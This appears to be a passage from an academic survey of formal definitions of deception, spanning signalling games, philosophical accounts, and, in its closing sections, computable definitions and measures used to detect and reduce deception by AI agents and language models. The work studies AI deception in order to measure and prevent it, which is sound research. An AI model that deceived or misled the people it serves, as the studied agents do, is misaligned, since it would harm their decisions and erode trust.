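Another approach is to leave harm out of the definition of deception and ask when deception leads to it. In *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception*, Sobel (2023) proves several results, each identifying the changes in belief that leave some receivers worse off and none better off. The set of such changes depends on what we know about the receiver's preferences.

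| What we know about the receiver | Changes in belief that can only hurt |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The truth loses credence, and the false possibilities gain it in proportion to what they already had |
| Each state has one right action, and all others are worth nothing | The truth becomes less probable relative to at least one false possibility, and no more probable relative to any |
| The receiver will either accept or reject an offer | A good offer seems less likely to be good, or a bad one more likely to be |

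The first row covers, for example, a shift in credences from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) when the first state is the true one. If all the credence lost by the true state went to a single false state, some receivers might benefit by luck, because the action that suits that false state also suits the true one.

The second row fits the detective who must name one of three suspects. Clearing Harry can't hurt the detective, since it leaves Tom, the murderer, just as probable relative to Dick and more probable relative to Harry. The male choosing where to mate is in a different position because the beach is a compromise that suits two types of female, so a true signal that rules out aquatic females can lower his payoff by 2.

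The third row helps with the flood warning that made B's credences more accurate about the two crossings together but less accurate about the bridge. If B is only deciding between the bridge and the ferry, only the loss of accuracy about the bridge matters. So B's aims determine which of B's beliefs to score.

The drawback of this approach is that the same words can be deceptive for one listener and not for another. Sobel accepts that the right definition depends on the context, such as whether customers are choosing between products, deciding how much to buy or deciding whether to buy at all. When nothing is known about their preferences, only the first row is safe, and it covers very few changes in belief.

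### What A owed B

People can resent a deception that left them no worse off. One common explanation, inspired by Kant, is that deceivers interfere with another person's agency, whatever that person was trying to do. This explanation tends to imply that nearly all deception, including white lies, is seriously wrong.

The philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's account starts from treating another person's ends as reasons. An argument from that starting point might go like this:

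1. If B is trying to do something harmless, this gives A a reason to help, or at least not to get in the way.
2. B's success depends on being right about certain things.
3. If A misleads B about those things for money, A treats B's aim as though it counted for nothing.
4. So A owes B the truth about them.

On this argument, A must not mislead B about the bridge, but owes a murderer no truth about where his victim is hiding.

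The argument doesn't easily account for lies that serve the other person's aims. Suppose B has a hospital appointment, and A knows that B will be late if B takes the bridge, because B always stops there to watch the boats. A falsely says the bridge is closed, so B takes the ferry and arrives on time. A has treated B's aim as a reason and acted on it, yet B could still object to the lie. A defender could reply that B also wants not to be mistaken, as Fehige and Wessels think most people do. But then the lie wrongs B only because B has this desire, and someone who didn't care about being fooled would have no complaint.

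Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, judges influence by what people would think under better conditions. In these "semi-ideal" conditions, a person has seen all the relevant information that is publicly available and has had enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs away from those she would then endorse. It is manipulative if it tends to make her choose something that she would then regard as worse than what she would otherwise have chosen. The argument for this standard is roughly:

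1. We could instead judge influence by whether it leads people to justified beliefs and good choices.
2. Hiding a vaccine's side effects from someone who would overreact to them would then be acceptable, because it leads her to the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe.
3. But this looks like deception, and allowing it means letting someone else decide what she should believe and value.
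4. So the standard should be what she would endorse herself.

Tarsney proposes this rule for AI systems, partly because people disagree about whether such systems have intentions. Whoever applies the rule needs to know something about the listener's aims, but the speaker doesn't.

The word "publicly" causes a problem. Suppose an official website wrongly lists the bridge as closed, and B would have a credence of only 0.1 that it is open after reading everything publicly available. B hasn't seen the website and starts at 0.5. A, who has just walked across, says that the bridge is closed, and B's credence falls to 0.2. This lie isn't deceptive by Tarsney's definition because it brings B closer to 0.1. Telling the truth would have been deceptive if it had raised B's credence to 0.9. Tarsney could avoid this by including what the speaker knows, but then applying the definition would require finding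 out what an AI system knows, which the definition was meant to avoid.

### The same warning from three speakers

Suppose the tunnel is flooded, the bridge is open and B is on the way to the bridge. A says, "The tunnel is flooded." B concludes that the bridge is probably shut too, takes the ferry and gets 1 instead of 3. A might say this in three different frames of mind:

- *Knowing.* A knows that B wants to use the bridge and would settle for the ferry. A mentions the flood so that B will think the bridge is shut.
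- *Mistaken.* A thinks B is heading for the tunnel and wants to save B a wasted walk.
- *Indifferent.* The ferry's licence requires A to tell every passer-by about floods, and A gives no thought to where B is going.

| Does A deceive B about the bridge? | Knowing | Mistaken | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional definition | Yes | No | No |
| Berger | Yes | No | No |
| Fallis and Lewis, if we score B's belief about the bridge separately | Yes | No | No |
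| Skyrms, if A gives such warnings regularly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney, if the bridge's condition is public | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohen | No | No | No |

Skyrms and Tarsney look only at the warning's effects, which are the same in each case. Cohen requires A to communicate a falsehood, and A never does. The verdict does change under the other three definitions, but not because of what A knows about B's aims. Suppose A wants B to go home, and wrongly thinks B would rather do that than take the ferry. A mentions the flood to make B think the bridge is shut, and B takes the ferry. The plan has failed because A misjudged B's aims, but A has still deceived B by the traditional definition and Berger's. This version is harder to classify under Fallis and Lewis's definition, because A earns the fare but didn't give the warning in order to earn it.

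The argument from B's ends separates the mistaken speaker from the indifferent one, which none of these definitions does. The mistaken speaker tried to help B with what seemed to be B's aim, while the indifferent speaker gave B's aim no weight, although asking where B was going would have taken only a moment.

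## Deceiving someone who expects it

A false sign can mislead B even if B knows exactly how often A puts one up. In the first signalling game, the bridge was open on one in six of the days with a sign. B correctly allowed for this, so seeing a sign lowered B's credence that the bridge was open from 1/2 to 1/6. But on the days when the bridge was open despite the sign, this change moved B's credence away from the truth.

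That game has only two states, so when credence in one falls, credence in the other rises. With three states, it can be unclear whether a sender still deceives a receiver who has adjusted to being tricked.

### A firefly that has adapted

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* describes a male firefly exploring a new part of a forest. The area may contain a mate, a predatory firefly of another species, or nothing. Mates flash to show where they are, and at some point the predators start copying them. Suppose a predator is there and flashes.

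| What is there | Before the flash | After it, for a naive male | After it, for an adapted male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Predator (actual) | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The naive male responds as his ancestors did before the copying began. He becomes certain of a mate and rules out the predator that is about to eat him, so the flash has misled him. The adapted male's population has had time to adjust to the copying. Mates are twice as common as predators and both always flash, so after a flash he still considers a mate twice as likely as a predator. He has correctly ruled out "nothing", and his credence in a predator has doubled.

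For the adapted male, the flash is like the empty cup in the street performer's game, so Fallis and Lewis call it "sneaky" but not deceptive. On their view, the first predators to copy the flash were deceivers, but their descendants are not, even though they do exactly the same thing.

The adapted male may still get eaten. Suppose his payoff is 3 for mating, -4 for being eaten and -1 for a wasted flight. Before the flash, approaching has an expected payoff of -1/6, so he stays away. After the flash, it is 2/3, so he approaches. One commenter on the essay objects to judging the flash only by his credence in the actual state, because his credence in a mate has also doubled, and that is why he approaches. The commenter suggests judging the flash by how good approaching seems to him. By that standard the flash has misled him, because it made approaching look better when it would in fact kill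 him.

The essay considers renaming the flash a "mating or prey-luring signal", which would make it true whoever sends it. It compares this with an executive's remark that a lie may not really be a lie if everybody knows about it. But the two uses of the flash are not equal, because mates would flash even if there were no predators, whereas predators flash this way only because mates do. Fallis and Lewis have since changed their verdict. Under the theory of meaning in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, mimicry does mislead.

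### Good people, evil people and liars

Another comment on the essay gives a human version of the problem. Suppose that in every hundred people, 49 are good and 51 are evil. The good people all tell the truth, and so do all but two of the evil ones. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" The stranger is one of the liars and says yes.

Only good people and evil liars say yes, and together they make up 51% of the population. Your credence that the stranger is good therefore rises to 49/51, or about 96%, and your credence that the stranger is an evil liar rises to 2/51, or about 4%. Whether this has misled you depends on how we divide the states:

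| Division | Before the answer | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Good, evil but truthful, evil liar | 49%, 49%, 2% | 96%, 0%, 4% |
| Good, evil | 49%, 51% | 96%, 4% |

In the first row, you have ruled out only a false possibility, and your credence in the actual state has doubled. If ruling out a falsehood always makes beliefs more accurate, as Fallis and Lewis argue, then the liar has made yours more accurate. The Brier measure does not count this as an improvement, as was also the case when the detective cleared Harry. In the second row, your credence in the actual state has fallen from 51% to 4%, which is misleading on every measure.

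The second division seems better if you are deciding whether to make friends with the stranger. You want to know whether the stranger is evil, and the lie has made you almost certain of the wrong answer, even though you know that 2% of people are evil liars.

A division is harder to choose in the firefly case. The flash misleads the male if we ask only whether a mate is there, since his credence that there isn't one falls from 2/3 to 1/3, but it informs him if we ask only whether a predator is there. He has reason to care about both questions. The commenter's suggestion combines them by looking at the value of approaching, but then the verdict depends on the male's preferences. If he valued mating at 1, being eaten at −10 and a wasted flight at 0, the flash would make approaching look worse, and he would be better informed about what to do.

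A further objection is that strategic evil people would all lie, so everyone would say yes and the answer would carry no information. The original commenter replies that some evil people may be willing to kick puppies but not to lie. The lie works only if enough of them say no, since otherwise "yes" isn't informative. But there could be many more liars and it would still work. If 12% of people were evil liars and 39% were evil but truthful, a "yes" would still raise your credence that the stranger was good to about 80%.

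### Sobel's definition

Fallis and Lewis compare the receiver's credences after a signal with those before it. Sobel compares them instead with the credences that another available message would have produced. Write μ(· | m) for the receiver's credences over all the states after message m. If the actual state is θ, then m is deceptive if there is another message n that leaves the receiver with some credence in θ, and

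μ(· | m) = p μ(· | n) + (1 − p) ρ

- p is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1.
- ρ is a set of credences that gives the actual state 0.

The receiver's credences after message m are a mixture of the credences after n and credences that give the truth zero probability. Sobel proves that this is true exactly when m, compared with n, lowers the receiver's credence in the truth and does not lower the credence in any other state by a larger factor.

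In the crossing case, A could have left the sign down, and B would then have been certain that the bridge was open. With the sign up, B has credence 1/6 that the bridge is open and 5/6 that it is shut. These credences are a weighted average of what B would have believed without the sign, with weight 1/6, and the false belief that the bridge is certainly shut, with weight 5/6, so the sign is deceptive by Sobel's definition.

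Sobel also defines strong deception, in which the better message would have moved the receiver straight towards the truth:

μ(· | n) = p μ(· | m) + (1 − p) I(· | θ)

Here I(· | θ) means certainty that θ is the actual state. With two states, every deceptive message is strongly deceptive, because credences can move only towards the truth or away from it, but strong deception is unusual with three or more states.

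Neither definition mentions the sender's intentions or either party's payoffs, and neither treats silence as a neutral starting point. Under Sobel's definition, if saying nothing leaves the receiver's credences unchanged, silence is deceptive whenever the sender could have said something that would have brought those credences closer to the truth.

Sobel gives two reasons for not using the receiver's earlier credences as the comparison. Suppose B starts with a credence of 1/2 that the bridge is open, but becomes so suspicious on reaching the approach that this credence drops to 1/10 whether or not there is a sign. If B's earlier credence is the comparison, A has misled B every day the bridge is open, even though A's choice about the sign made no difference and A had no way to avoid misleading B. By Sobel's definition, A hasn't deceived B, because no other message would have led to better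 credences.

A drawback of this approach is that it makes withholding information deceptive. Sobel accepts that revealing part of the truth is deceptive when the sender could have revealed all of it. On this view, a passenger who could tell the stranger beside him about his tumour and be believed deceives the stranger by staying silent, which is the result Mahon wanted to avoid.

### Deception in equilibrium

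Lying and deceiving are independent by Sobel's definition. If all reference writers exaggerate by the same amount and employers discount the praise by exactly that amount, the references are full of lies but the employers end up with accurate beliefs. If a few employers take the praise literally, the same references deceive only them.

In war, one side can deceive the other without lying. In a model by Hendricks and McAfee that Sobel discusses, an attacker knows which of two fronts is more valuable and moves forces where the defender may notice them. The attacker sometimes commits forces to the less valuable front so that the defender will guard the wrong one. This feint isn't a lie, because troop movements have no agreed meaning.

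It might seem that nobody could be deceived in an equilibrium, since each party is responding as well as possible to what the other does. Sobel shows that this is true only in some equilibria:

- If the receiver knows everything that the sender knows, there is nothing to deceive the receiver about.
- If the sender uses a different message in each state, the receiver always learns the truth.
- If the receiver's credences don't depend on the message, as when B ignores A's sign completely, no message can make them worse.

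Deception in equilibrium therefore requires a sender who has private information and reveals only some of it. In an example Sobel takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász, a sender knows whether something is good or bad, earns a reward for reporting that it is good, and incurs a larger penalty if a receiver checks and finds the report false. Checking is more burdensome for some receivers than for others.

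Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty is 4. If receivers check one favourable report in four, a sender with something bad to report breaks even on average by lying. If such senders lied more often, more receivers would find it worthwhile to check, and lying would bring an average loss. If they lied less often, fewer receivers would check, and lying would bring an average gain. In equilibrium, some of these senders lie. The receivers know exactly how common this is, but those who don't find it worthwhile to check still can't tell which reports are false, so each lie they don't check deceives them.

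People can be deceived even when they expect it, because knowing how often deception occurs makes a receiver's credences right on average but not necessarily in each case. The view that expecting deception prevents it confuses these two kinds of accuracy.

### Both versions of the three-state game

Sobel's definition also applies to the three-state mating game. In the version where terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, that signal leaves the male with credences of (1/2, 1/2, 0). The only other signal makes him certain that the female is aquatic. An amphibious female can't make his beliefs more accurate by sending that one, because it would rule out the truth, so the shared signal isn't deceptive.

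In the version with mixed signals, an amphibious female who signals "terrestrial" leaves the male with credences of (7/9, 2/9, 0). If she had signalled "amphibious", they would have been (2/9, 7/9, 0). The first set is a weighted average of the second (weight 2/7) and false certainty that she is terrestrial (weight 5/7), so her signal is deceptive. It is also strongly deceptive, because the second set lies on the straight line between the first set and the truth. Sobel thus agrees with Fallis and Lewis about both versions, and does not need to choose an accuracy measure to do so.

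The agreement depends on which signals the females can send. Suppose they can also send one that males would take as proof that a female is amphibious. No amphibious female sends it, because the male would take her to the water, where she gets 2 instead of 10. Everyone behaves as before, and the shared signal still leaves the male with credences of (1/2, 1/2, 0). But an amphibious female could now have told him the truth, so the shared signal is now deceptive by Sobel's definition. It seems odd that a signal nobody sends can make another signal deceptive, although we judge people partly by what they could have said.

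The same issue arises with the fireflies. Suppose a predator can only copy the flash of the male's species or stay dark, and only empty areas are ever dark. Darkness would then make the male certain that no predator was there, so the flash is the most informative signal the predator has, and it isn't deceptive. If the predator could also give its own courtship flash, which the male would recognise, copying his species' flash is deceptive.

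Sobel's definition also gives different answers depending on how the states are divided. The liar who says "yes" could have said "no", but only truthful evil people say "no". With three states, "no" would make you rule out the truth, that the stranger is an evil liar, so "yes" isn't deceptive. With two states, "no" would make you certain that the stranger is evil, which is true, so "yes" is strongly deceptive.

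### Misusing a signal

McWhirter (2016), in *Behavioural Deception and Formal Models of Communication*, defines deception relative to the population in which signals are exchanged. The idea is that receivers know how senders in general use a signal, but not how this particular sender does. As Fallis and Lewis set out the definition, a sender misuses a signal if two things are true:

- The actual state is more probable given that this sender sent the signal than given that an average member of the population did.
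- Some false state is less probable given that this sender sent it.

To deceive, the sender must also benefit from the misuse.

Suppose a hundred bridges are each open half the time. Ninety-nine keepers put up a "closed" sign only when their bridge is shut, but A puts one up every day. A traveller who can't tell the keepers apart will be about 99% sure, on seeing a sign, that the bridge is shut. Someone who knew that A had put it up would be only 50% sure, because A's sign gives no information about whether the bridge is open. If A's bridge is open, A has misused the sign. Expecting occasional deception doesn't protect the traveller, who knows that about one sign in a hundred is false but not that this sign is A's.

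Fallis and Lewis object that the definition fails when everyone cheats equally. Suppose all hundred keepers put up false signs on one in five open days. A does the same as the rest, so A's false signs don't count as misuse, yet each one still lowers a traveller's credence in the truth from 1/2 to 1/6. The definition therefore implies that a population of liars deceives nobody as long as they are all equally dishonest.

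They also describe misuse that misleads nobody. A signal usually changes a receiver's credences in three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but one sender uses it only in the first two states. When that sender uses it in the first state, the signal meets both conditions. The receiver would have learned more by knowing who sent it, but its credence in the true state has still risen.

### Signals that would stop working

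Godfrey-Smith's test is whether a use of a signal would undermine the signal by becoming more common. He applies it to the predatory firefly and to a male vervet monkey that gives false alarm calls to keep a rival away. With the first set of payoffs given above, the adapted male firefly approaches a flash only if there are more than four mates for every three predators, so he still approaches when there are two mates for every predator. If predators became common enough, he would ignore the flash, and it would no longer be useful to either kind of female. By this test, the predator's use is therefore deceptive.

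He doesn't count the shared signal of the mating game as deceptive, because terrestrial and amphibious females both help to sustain it.

Martínez (2015), in *Deception in Sender–Receiver Games*, objects that deceptive signals need not undermine communication, however frequent they are. Fallis and Lewis dispute one of his examples, but think he is right that some deceptive signals pass the test, as their own mixed signals do. The stranger's lie can be another example. Suppose you're willing to befriend anyone who is at least 40% likely to be good. If every evil person lied, a "yes" would leave you 49% sure the speaker was good, and you would still befriend them. More lying wouldn't change your response, so the lie isn't deceptive under the test. Yet when only 2% of people are evil liars, a liar's "yes" makes you 96% sure of something false.

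The test works best when the receiver is close to giving up on a signal. A receiver with little to lose may keep responding however often the signal is false, and these continued responses don't make the false signals honest.

### Meaning fixed by common interest

Another approach is to decide what a signal means before asking whether it deceives. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, derive the meaning from situations in which sender and receiver want the same thing. "Wolf" means there is a wolf because villagers use it to warn each other. A boy who shouts it for fun doesn't change its meaning, even if he shouts it often. Similarly, "Louis Vuitton" doesn't mean "plastic handbag", although sellers of fakes may account for most uses of the name.

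In this model, nature picks both the state and the context, and the receiver may not know the context. When a receptive female firefly flashes to a male of her own species, both do better if he comes. The flash therefore means "I am a female of your species, ready to mate", and it is false when a predator sends it, however well the males have adapted to such predators.

Skyrms and Barrett also simulate how deceptive use of signals could develop, based on wild capuchin monkeys. When researchers put pieces of banana on platforms, low-ranking monkeys sometimes gave false alarm calls, and nearby dominant monkeys fled about 40% of the time. In the simulation, a sender and a receiver start with two meaningless calls and repeat whatever has worked before. After a million rounds, they have usually settled on one call for "predator" and another for "no predator". In about a quarter of the later rounds,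 there is food to steal and no predator nearby. The sender typically learns to give the predator call in those rounds, and the receiver continues to flee.

A predator is present in half of the rounds, so roughly a third of these calls are false, the same proportion as with the fireflies. If chances to lie are much more common than one round in four, the lies eventually make the calls meaningless.

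Skyrms and Barrett acknowledge that their account doesn't cover a signal without a suitable context of common interest. In the three-state game, a male and a female want exactly the same thing only if she is aquatic. Only aquatic females send the aquatic signal, and they never send the shared one. The account therefore gives the shared signal no meaning and can't be used to judge whether it is true.

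Birch's *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014) avoids some of these gaps. It takes a signal's meaning from the nearest equilibrium in which each state has its own signal, even if the senders aren't in that equilibrium. But that equilibrium can be far from what the senders actually do. Skyrms and Barrett describe senders who use one signal in states 1 and 2, and use the other two almost equally often in state 3. On their reading of Birch, the slightly rarer of those two would mean state 2, although nobody sends it in that state.

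A more general objection is that a false signal need not deceive. Exaggerated references are false by Skyrms and Barrett's standard, because their words get their meaning from honest praise, but employers who discount them correctly aren't deceived. Fixing a signal's meaning tells us whether the sender has said something false, which is closer to a definition of lying. Whether the sender has deceived anyone also depends on what the receiver came to believe.

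### Deception in a fair arrangement

Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), thinks the analysis should start with the whole channel from states to acts, rather than with single signals. A sender turns states into signals and a receiver turns signals into acts, like an encoder and decoder in engineering. Each party can score the channel by how far the party's own payoffs fall short of the best possible. When their interests differ, they have to manage one channel for two purposes.

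Martínez applies this to Skyrms's three-state game. He identifies a range of channels in which neither party can do better without the other doing worse. The shared signal is at one end of the range. At the other end, terrestrial females have their own signal, amphibious and aquatic females share one, and the male never goes to the beach.

| Channel | Female's average payoff | Male's average payoff | Equilibrium? |
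|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the female | 10 | 8.7 | Yes |
| Halfway | 7.3 | 9.3 | No |
| Best for the male | 4.7 | 10 | Yes |

One way to produce the halfway channel is to use three signals, "land", "water" and "beach", with the male going wherever the signal indicates. Terrestrial females send "land" 30% of the time and "beach" otherwise. Amphibious females send "water" 70% of the time and "beach" otherwise, and aquatic females always send "water". After "beach", the male's credence is 0.7 that the female is terrestrial, 0.3 that she is amphibious and 0 that she is aquatic. So when an amphibious female sends "beach", his credence in her true type falls from 0.33 to 0.3, while his credence that she is terrestrial rises to 0.7. She also gets a payoff of 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type. This is deception by Skyrms's definition, and the signal is also misleading by Fallis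 and Lewis's test.

Martínez finds this awkward because the channel treats the two parties equally. He also points out that receivers can manipulate senders. In the channel that is best for the male, the male never goes to the beach, even though most females would do better there. If the female is manipulating him at the other end of the range, then he is also manipulating her here. But he does it by withholding an option, which is regimentation rather than deception.

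The halfway channel can be fair and still use deceptive signals, just as friends who agree to play poker for equal stakes can still deceive each other by bluffing. Each party would get the same payoffs without misleading signals if every female revealed her type and the male took amphibious females to the beach 30% of the time and terrestrial females 70% of the time. A definition that separates these two arrangements captures a real difference in whether the male knows what he is agreeing to.

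Neither version is stable, because in the first an amphibious female does better by always sending "beach", and in the second the male does better by never going to the beach. Martínez accepts that no equilibrium reaches any of the fairer compromises.

*Comment on “Deception as Cooperation”* (2021), a reply to Martínez, agrees that senders and receivers have different interests in what a signal should convey. But it distinguishes signals designed to reflect the facts that matter to a decision from signals designed to control someone else's decision. Its example is a public health agency that advises people not to buy face masks during a shortage, to save them for doctors. The advice may be a good way to distribute masks if it is considered only as part of a channel from states to acts, but it is dishonest as information about how to avoid disease.

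A single signal can do both, so the distinction needs a test. One possible test is whether the plan would still work if the receiver knew the truth. The agency's plan would probably fail if people learned that masks would protect them, whereas an open request to leave the masks for doctors could still persuade some of them. By this test, an amphibious female who sends "beach" in the halfway channel is controlling the male, because he would go to the water if he knew her type.

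One commenter on the reply points out that the agency would also lose credibility, which a one-round model leaves out. Another says that if receivers in a network of mostly honest senders can't identify the deceivers, they must put up with being misled, trust everyone less and lose much of the value of honest messages, or spend effort checking. This harm also falls on honest senders, and comparing one sender's payoffs with one receiver's doesn't count it.

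### What each account compares

The accounts disagree about the adapted firefly largely because they compare his beliefs, or his response to the flash, with different things.

| Account | What it compares the receiver's beliefs with | Does the predator deceive the adapted male? |
|---|---|---|
| Skyrms | His beliefs before the signal, one state at a time | Yes, because he gives more credence to a mate |
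| Fallis and Lewis's first account | His beliefs before the signal, scored as a whole | No |
| Sobel | The beliefs that another available message would have given him | Only if the predator had a more revealing signal |
| McWhirter | The beliefs he would have if he knew how this sender uses the signal | Yes |
| Godfrey-Smith | None; compares his present response with his response if the predators' use became more common | Yes, if he would then ignore the flash |
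| Skyrms and Barrett | None; compares the actual state with what the signal means where interests coincide | Yes, because no mate is there |
| Martínez | None; compares the payoffs of the whole channel with those of other channels | Gives no separate verdict on a single signal |

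## Definitions that can be computed, compared with human judgement

A computer can apply a definition of deception only if the definition spells out what counts as a belief and an intention, or replaces them with something measurable. Some researchers in artificial intelligence define belief and intention by how an agent would behave in other circumstances. Others ignore the speaker's intentions and measure the effect on the listener.

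### Belief and intention in a causal game

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, translated Carson's version of the traditional definition into a kind of diagram. A structural causal game has arrows that show how chance events, the agents' decisions and their payoffs affect each other. Because the arrows stand for causes, we can work out what an agent would have done if some part of the game had been different. This gives two definitions:

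- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the claim was false.
- An agent intends to influence something if doing so was the reason for its decision. If the effect had already been certain, the agent would have decided differently.

An agent S then deceives another agent T about a claim if:

1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
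2. T believes the claim, and it is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

In their main example, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The defender knows its own strength and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An attacker sees only this choice. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 if the attacker does not attack. It also gets 1 for retreating when weak or defending when strong.

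| Weak defender's action | Payoff if the attacker attacks | Payoff if the attacker holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Retreats | 1 | 3 |
| Defends | 0 | 2 |

In one equilibrium, the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. A weak defender gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating. An attacker who holds back is right nine times out of ten.

A weak defender meets all three conditions. It defends in order to stop the attack, since it would retreat and get a payoff of 3 if the attacker were certain to hold back. The attacker believes the defender is strong, because the attacker holds back, as it would if it saw that the defender was strong, and would attack if it saw that the defender was weak. The defender doesn't believe it is strong, because it defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on the claim.

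The attacker's credence that the defender is strong is 0.9 both before and after the defender acts, so under Fallis and Lewis's test, the weak defender hasn't misled the attacker but only avoided revealing its weakness. Sobel's definition, however, counts this as deception if the attacker would take a retreat as proof of weakness.

Defining belief by behaviour has the odd result that a strong defender doesn't believe it is strong, even though it has observed its own strength, because it would defend in any case. Similarly, if the healer who sincerely recommends a useless remedy would keep selling it even after finding out that it was useless, then by this definition he doesn't believe in it and counts as deceiving his patients. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions.

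### Aiming at a decision instead of a belief

The traditional definition requires the deceiver to aim at a false belief, while the first of these three conditions requires the deceiver to aim at influencing the other agent's decision. Deceivers usually do both, as with the false sign. But suppose B is already on the ferry, and A falsely tells B that the bridge is closed so that B won't regret paying for the ferry. A has deceived B by the traditional definition but not by the causal-game definition, because B has no decision left to make.

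The definition excludes honest accidents. In one example, a submarine sends another the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message, so the second submarine gets the location wrong. The sender wanted the other crew to avoid the mines and didn't intend the decision they actually made. In a second example, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time wrongly calls a ball in. The umpire believes the call, so the third condition isn't met.

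It has more trouble with option restrictions. Suppose B prefers the bridge however long the ferry takes. B thinks the ferry takes ten minutes, but it takes an hour, and B would choose the tunnel over an hour on the ferry. A knows all this and closes the bridge while B watches. B takes the ferry.

- A intends B's decision, since A wouldn't have closed the bridge if B had been going to take the ferry anyway.
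- B believes that the ferry takes ten minutes, which is false.
- A doesn't believe it.

By this definition, A deceives B about the length of the crossing by openly closing a bridge. That verdict seems wrong, because B made that mistake without A's help.

The obvious repair is to require that S cause T's false belief. Ward and colleagues describe the second condition as if it already required this, but as written it requires only that T have a false belief. Their account of intention doesn't add the requirement either. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that intending an outcome in this sense implies that the agent's action caused it. Here the outcome is B's decision, which A did cause, so the account doesn't require A to have caused B's false belief.

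Adding the requirement still wouldn't exclude the case, because the definition infers beliefs from behaviour. While the bridge is open, B would take it whatever B had observed about the ferry, so under the definition B doesn't believe that the ferry takes ten minutes. Once A closes the bridge, B's choice depends on the crossing time, so B does believe it. A has therefore caused a false belief in the technical sense, although nothing in B's mind about the ferry has changed. A better definition would infer B's beliefs from a fixed set of choices, such as bets on the crossing time, so that removing an option couldn't create a belief.

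Ward and co-authors proved in earlier work on incentives to deceive that nobody can deceive an agent about a variable it observes. If that holds here too, A can't deceive B about whether the bridge is open while B watches it close. The result doesn't cover the ferry's length, which B hasn't observed.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, wrote a program that applies the three conditions to every possible starting situation in a small game. The program does not check whether S caused T's mistake, so it would flag the closed bridge. They used it to train agents in two games, rejecting any strategy it flagged as deceptive. For comparison, they also trained agents while removing all of the sender's influence over the receiver.

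Both methods produced an honest defender in the war game. In the second game, the sender sees a number and the receiver bets on it. The sender usually gains from a correct bet, but one time in ten it can gain more from a particular wrong one. Agents trained to reject only deceptive strategies learned to report the number honestly. Agents that weren't allowed to influence the receiver during training learned nothing, because influencing the bet was the sender's only way to gain. A rule against deception has to allow honest influence, so it matters whether the rule also forbids closing bridges openly.

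### Regret and belief misalignment

Other researchers measure only the effect on the listener. Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, propose that a speaker deceives a listener if the listener would have done better without the conversation. Their measure is regret:

Regret = listener's payoff from acting on its initial beliefs − listener's payoff from acting on its beliefs after the conversation

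Positive regret counts as deception and negative regret as altruism, although the printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which doesn't fit this description. The payoff can be whatever the listener cares about, including having accurate beliefs. The forum essay *Formalizing Deception* similarly counts an observation as deceptive if it makes the wrong decision more likely, and admits that this has strange results.

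A later measure covers only beliefs. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe the world as a list of features, each true (1) or false (0). The listener's distance from the truth is the sum of the gaps between each feature's actual value and the listener's credence that the feature is true.

Belief misalignment = (distance after the conversation − distance before it) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

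For example, suppose a buyer wrongly thinks that a house has a garage and a basement, but is right about three other features. After three truthful messages from the seller, the buyer is right about all five. The distance has fallen from 2 to 0, so belief misalignment is −2 ÷ 3, or about −0.67.

This formula uses plain distances, so it rewards exaggeration, unlike the strictly proper accuracy measures. The problem doesn't arise if the speaker knows the facts, as the speakers in the 2025 study did.

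Two earlier versions of the crossing case show how the measures can give different results. In both, the bridge is open and B gets 1 from the ferry.

The first is the true flood warning that makes B doubt the bridge. B's credence that the tunnel is usable falls from 0.8 to 0, and its credence that the bridge is open falls from 0.8 to 0.25. The total distance from the truth falls from 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 to 0 + 0.75 = 0.75. But B now takes the ferry and gets 1 instead of 3.

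In the second example, B is meeting a friend on the bridge and walks there despite the false sign. The sign lowers B's credence that the bridge is open from 1/2 to 1/6, so the distance from the truth rises from 1/2 to 5/6, but B still gets 9.

| What A does | Belief misalignment | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the flood so that B will doubt the bridge | −0.25 | 2 |
| Puts up a false sign, but B walks to the bridge anyway | 0.33 | 0 |

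By the traditional definition, A deceives B in either case if B comes to believe that the bridge is shut. Each measure fails to count one of these cases as deception. The regret measure also counts some honest remarks as deception, such as correcting a false rumour that had kept a driver away from a motorway accident.

If A closes a bridge openly and B's beliefs stay accurate, there is no belief misalignment. It is less clear whether the closure counts as deception under the regret definition. B would certainly have done better without A, which fits Abdulhai and colleagues' verbal summary of deception. But their formula assumes that the speaker changes only the listener's beliefs, so each action has the same payoff before and after. Applying the formula to option restrictions would classify every unwelcome restriction as deception.

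### How the measures compare with people's ratings

In the 2024 study, 50 people rated how deceptive a speaker was in short interactions, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person rated ten interactions from each of three scenarios, giving 1,500 ratings in all. The researchers calculated the correlation between regret and these ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

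| Scenario | Regret about payoffs | Regret about beliefs | Both combined | Ratings by the language model GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a house | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

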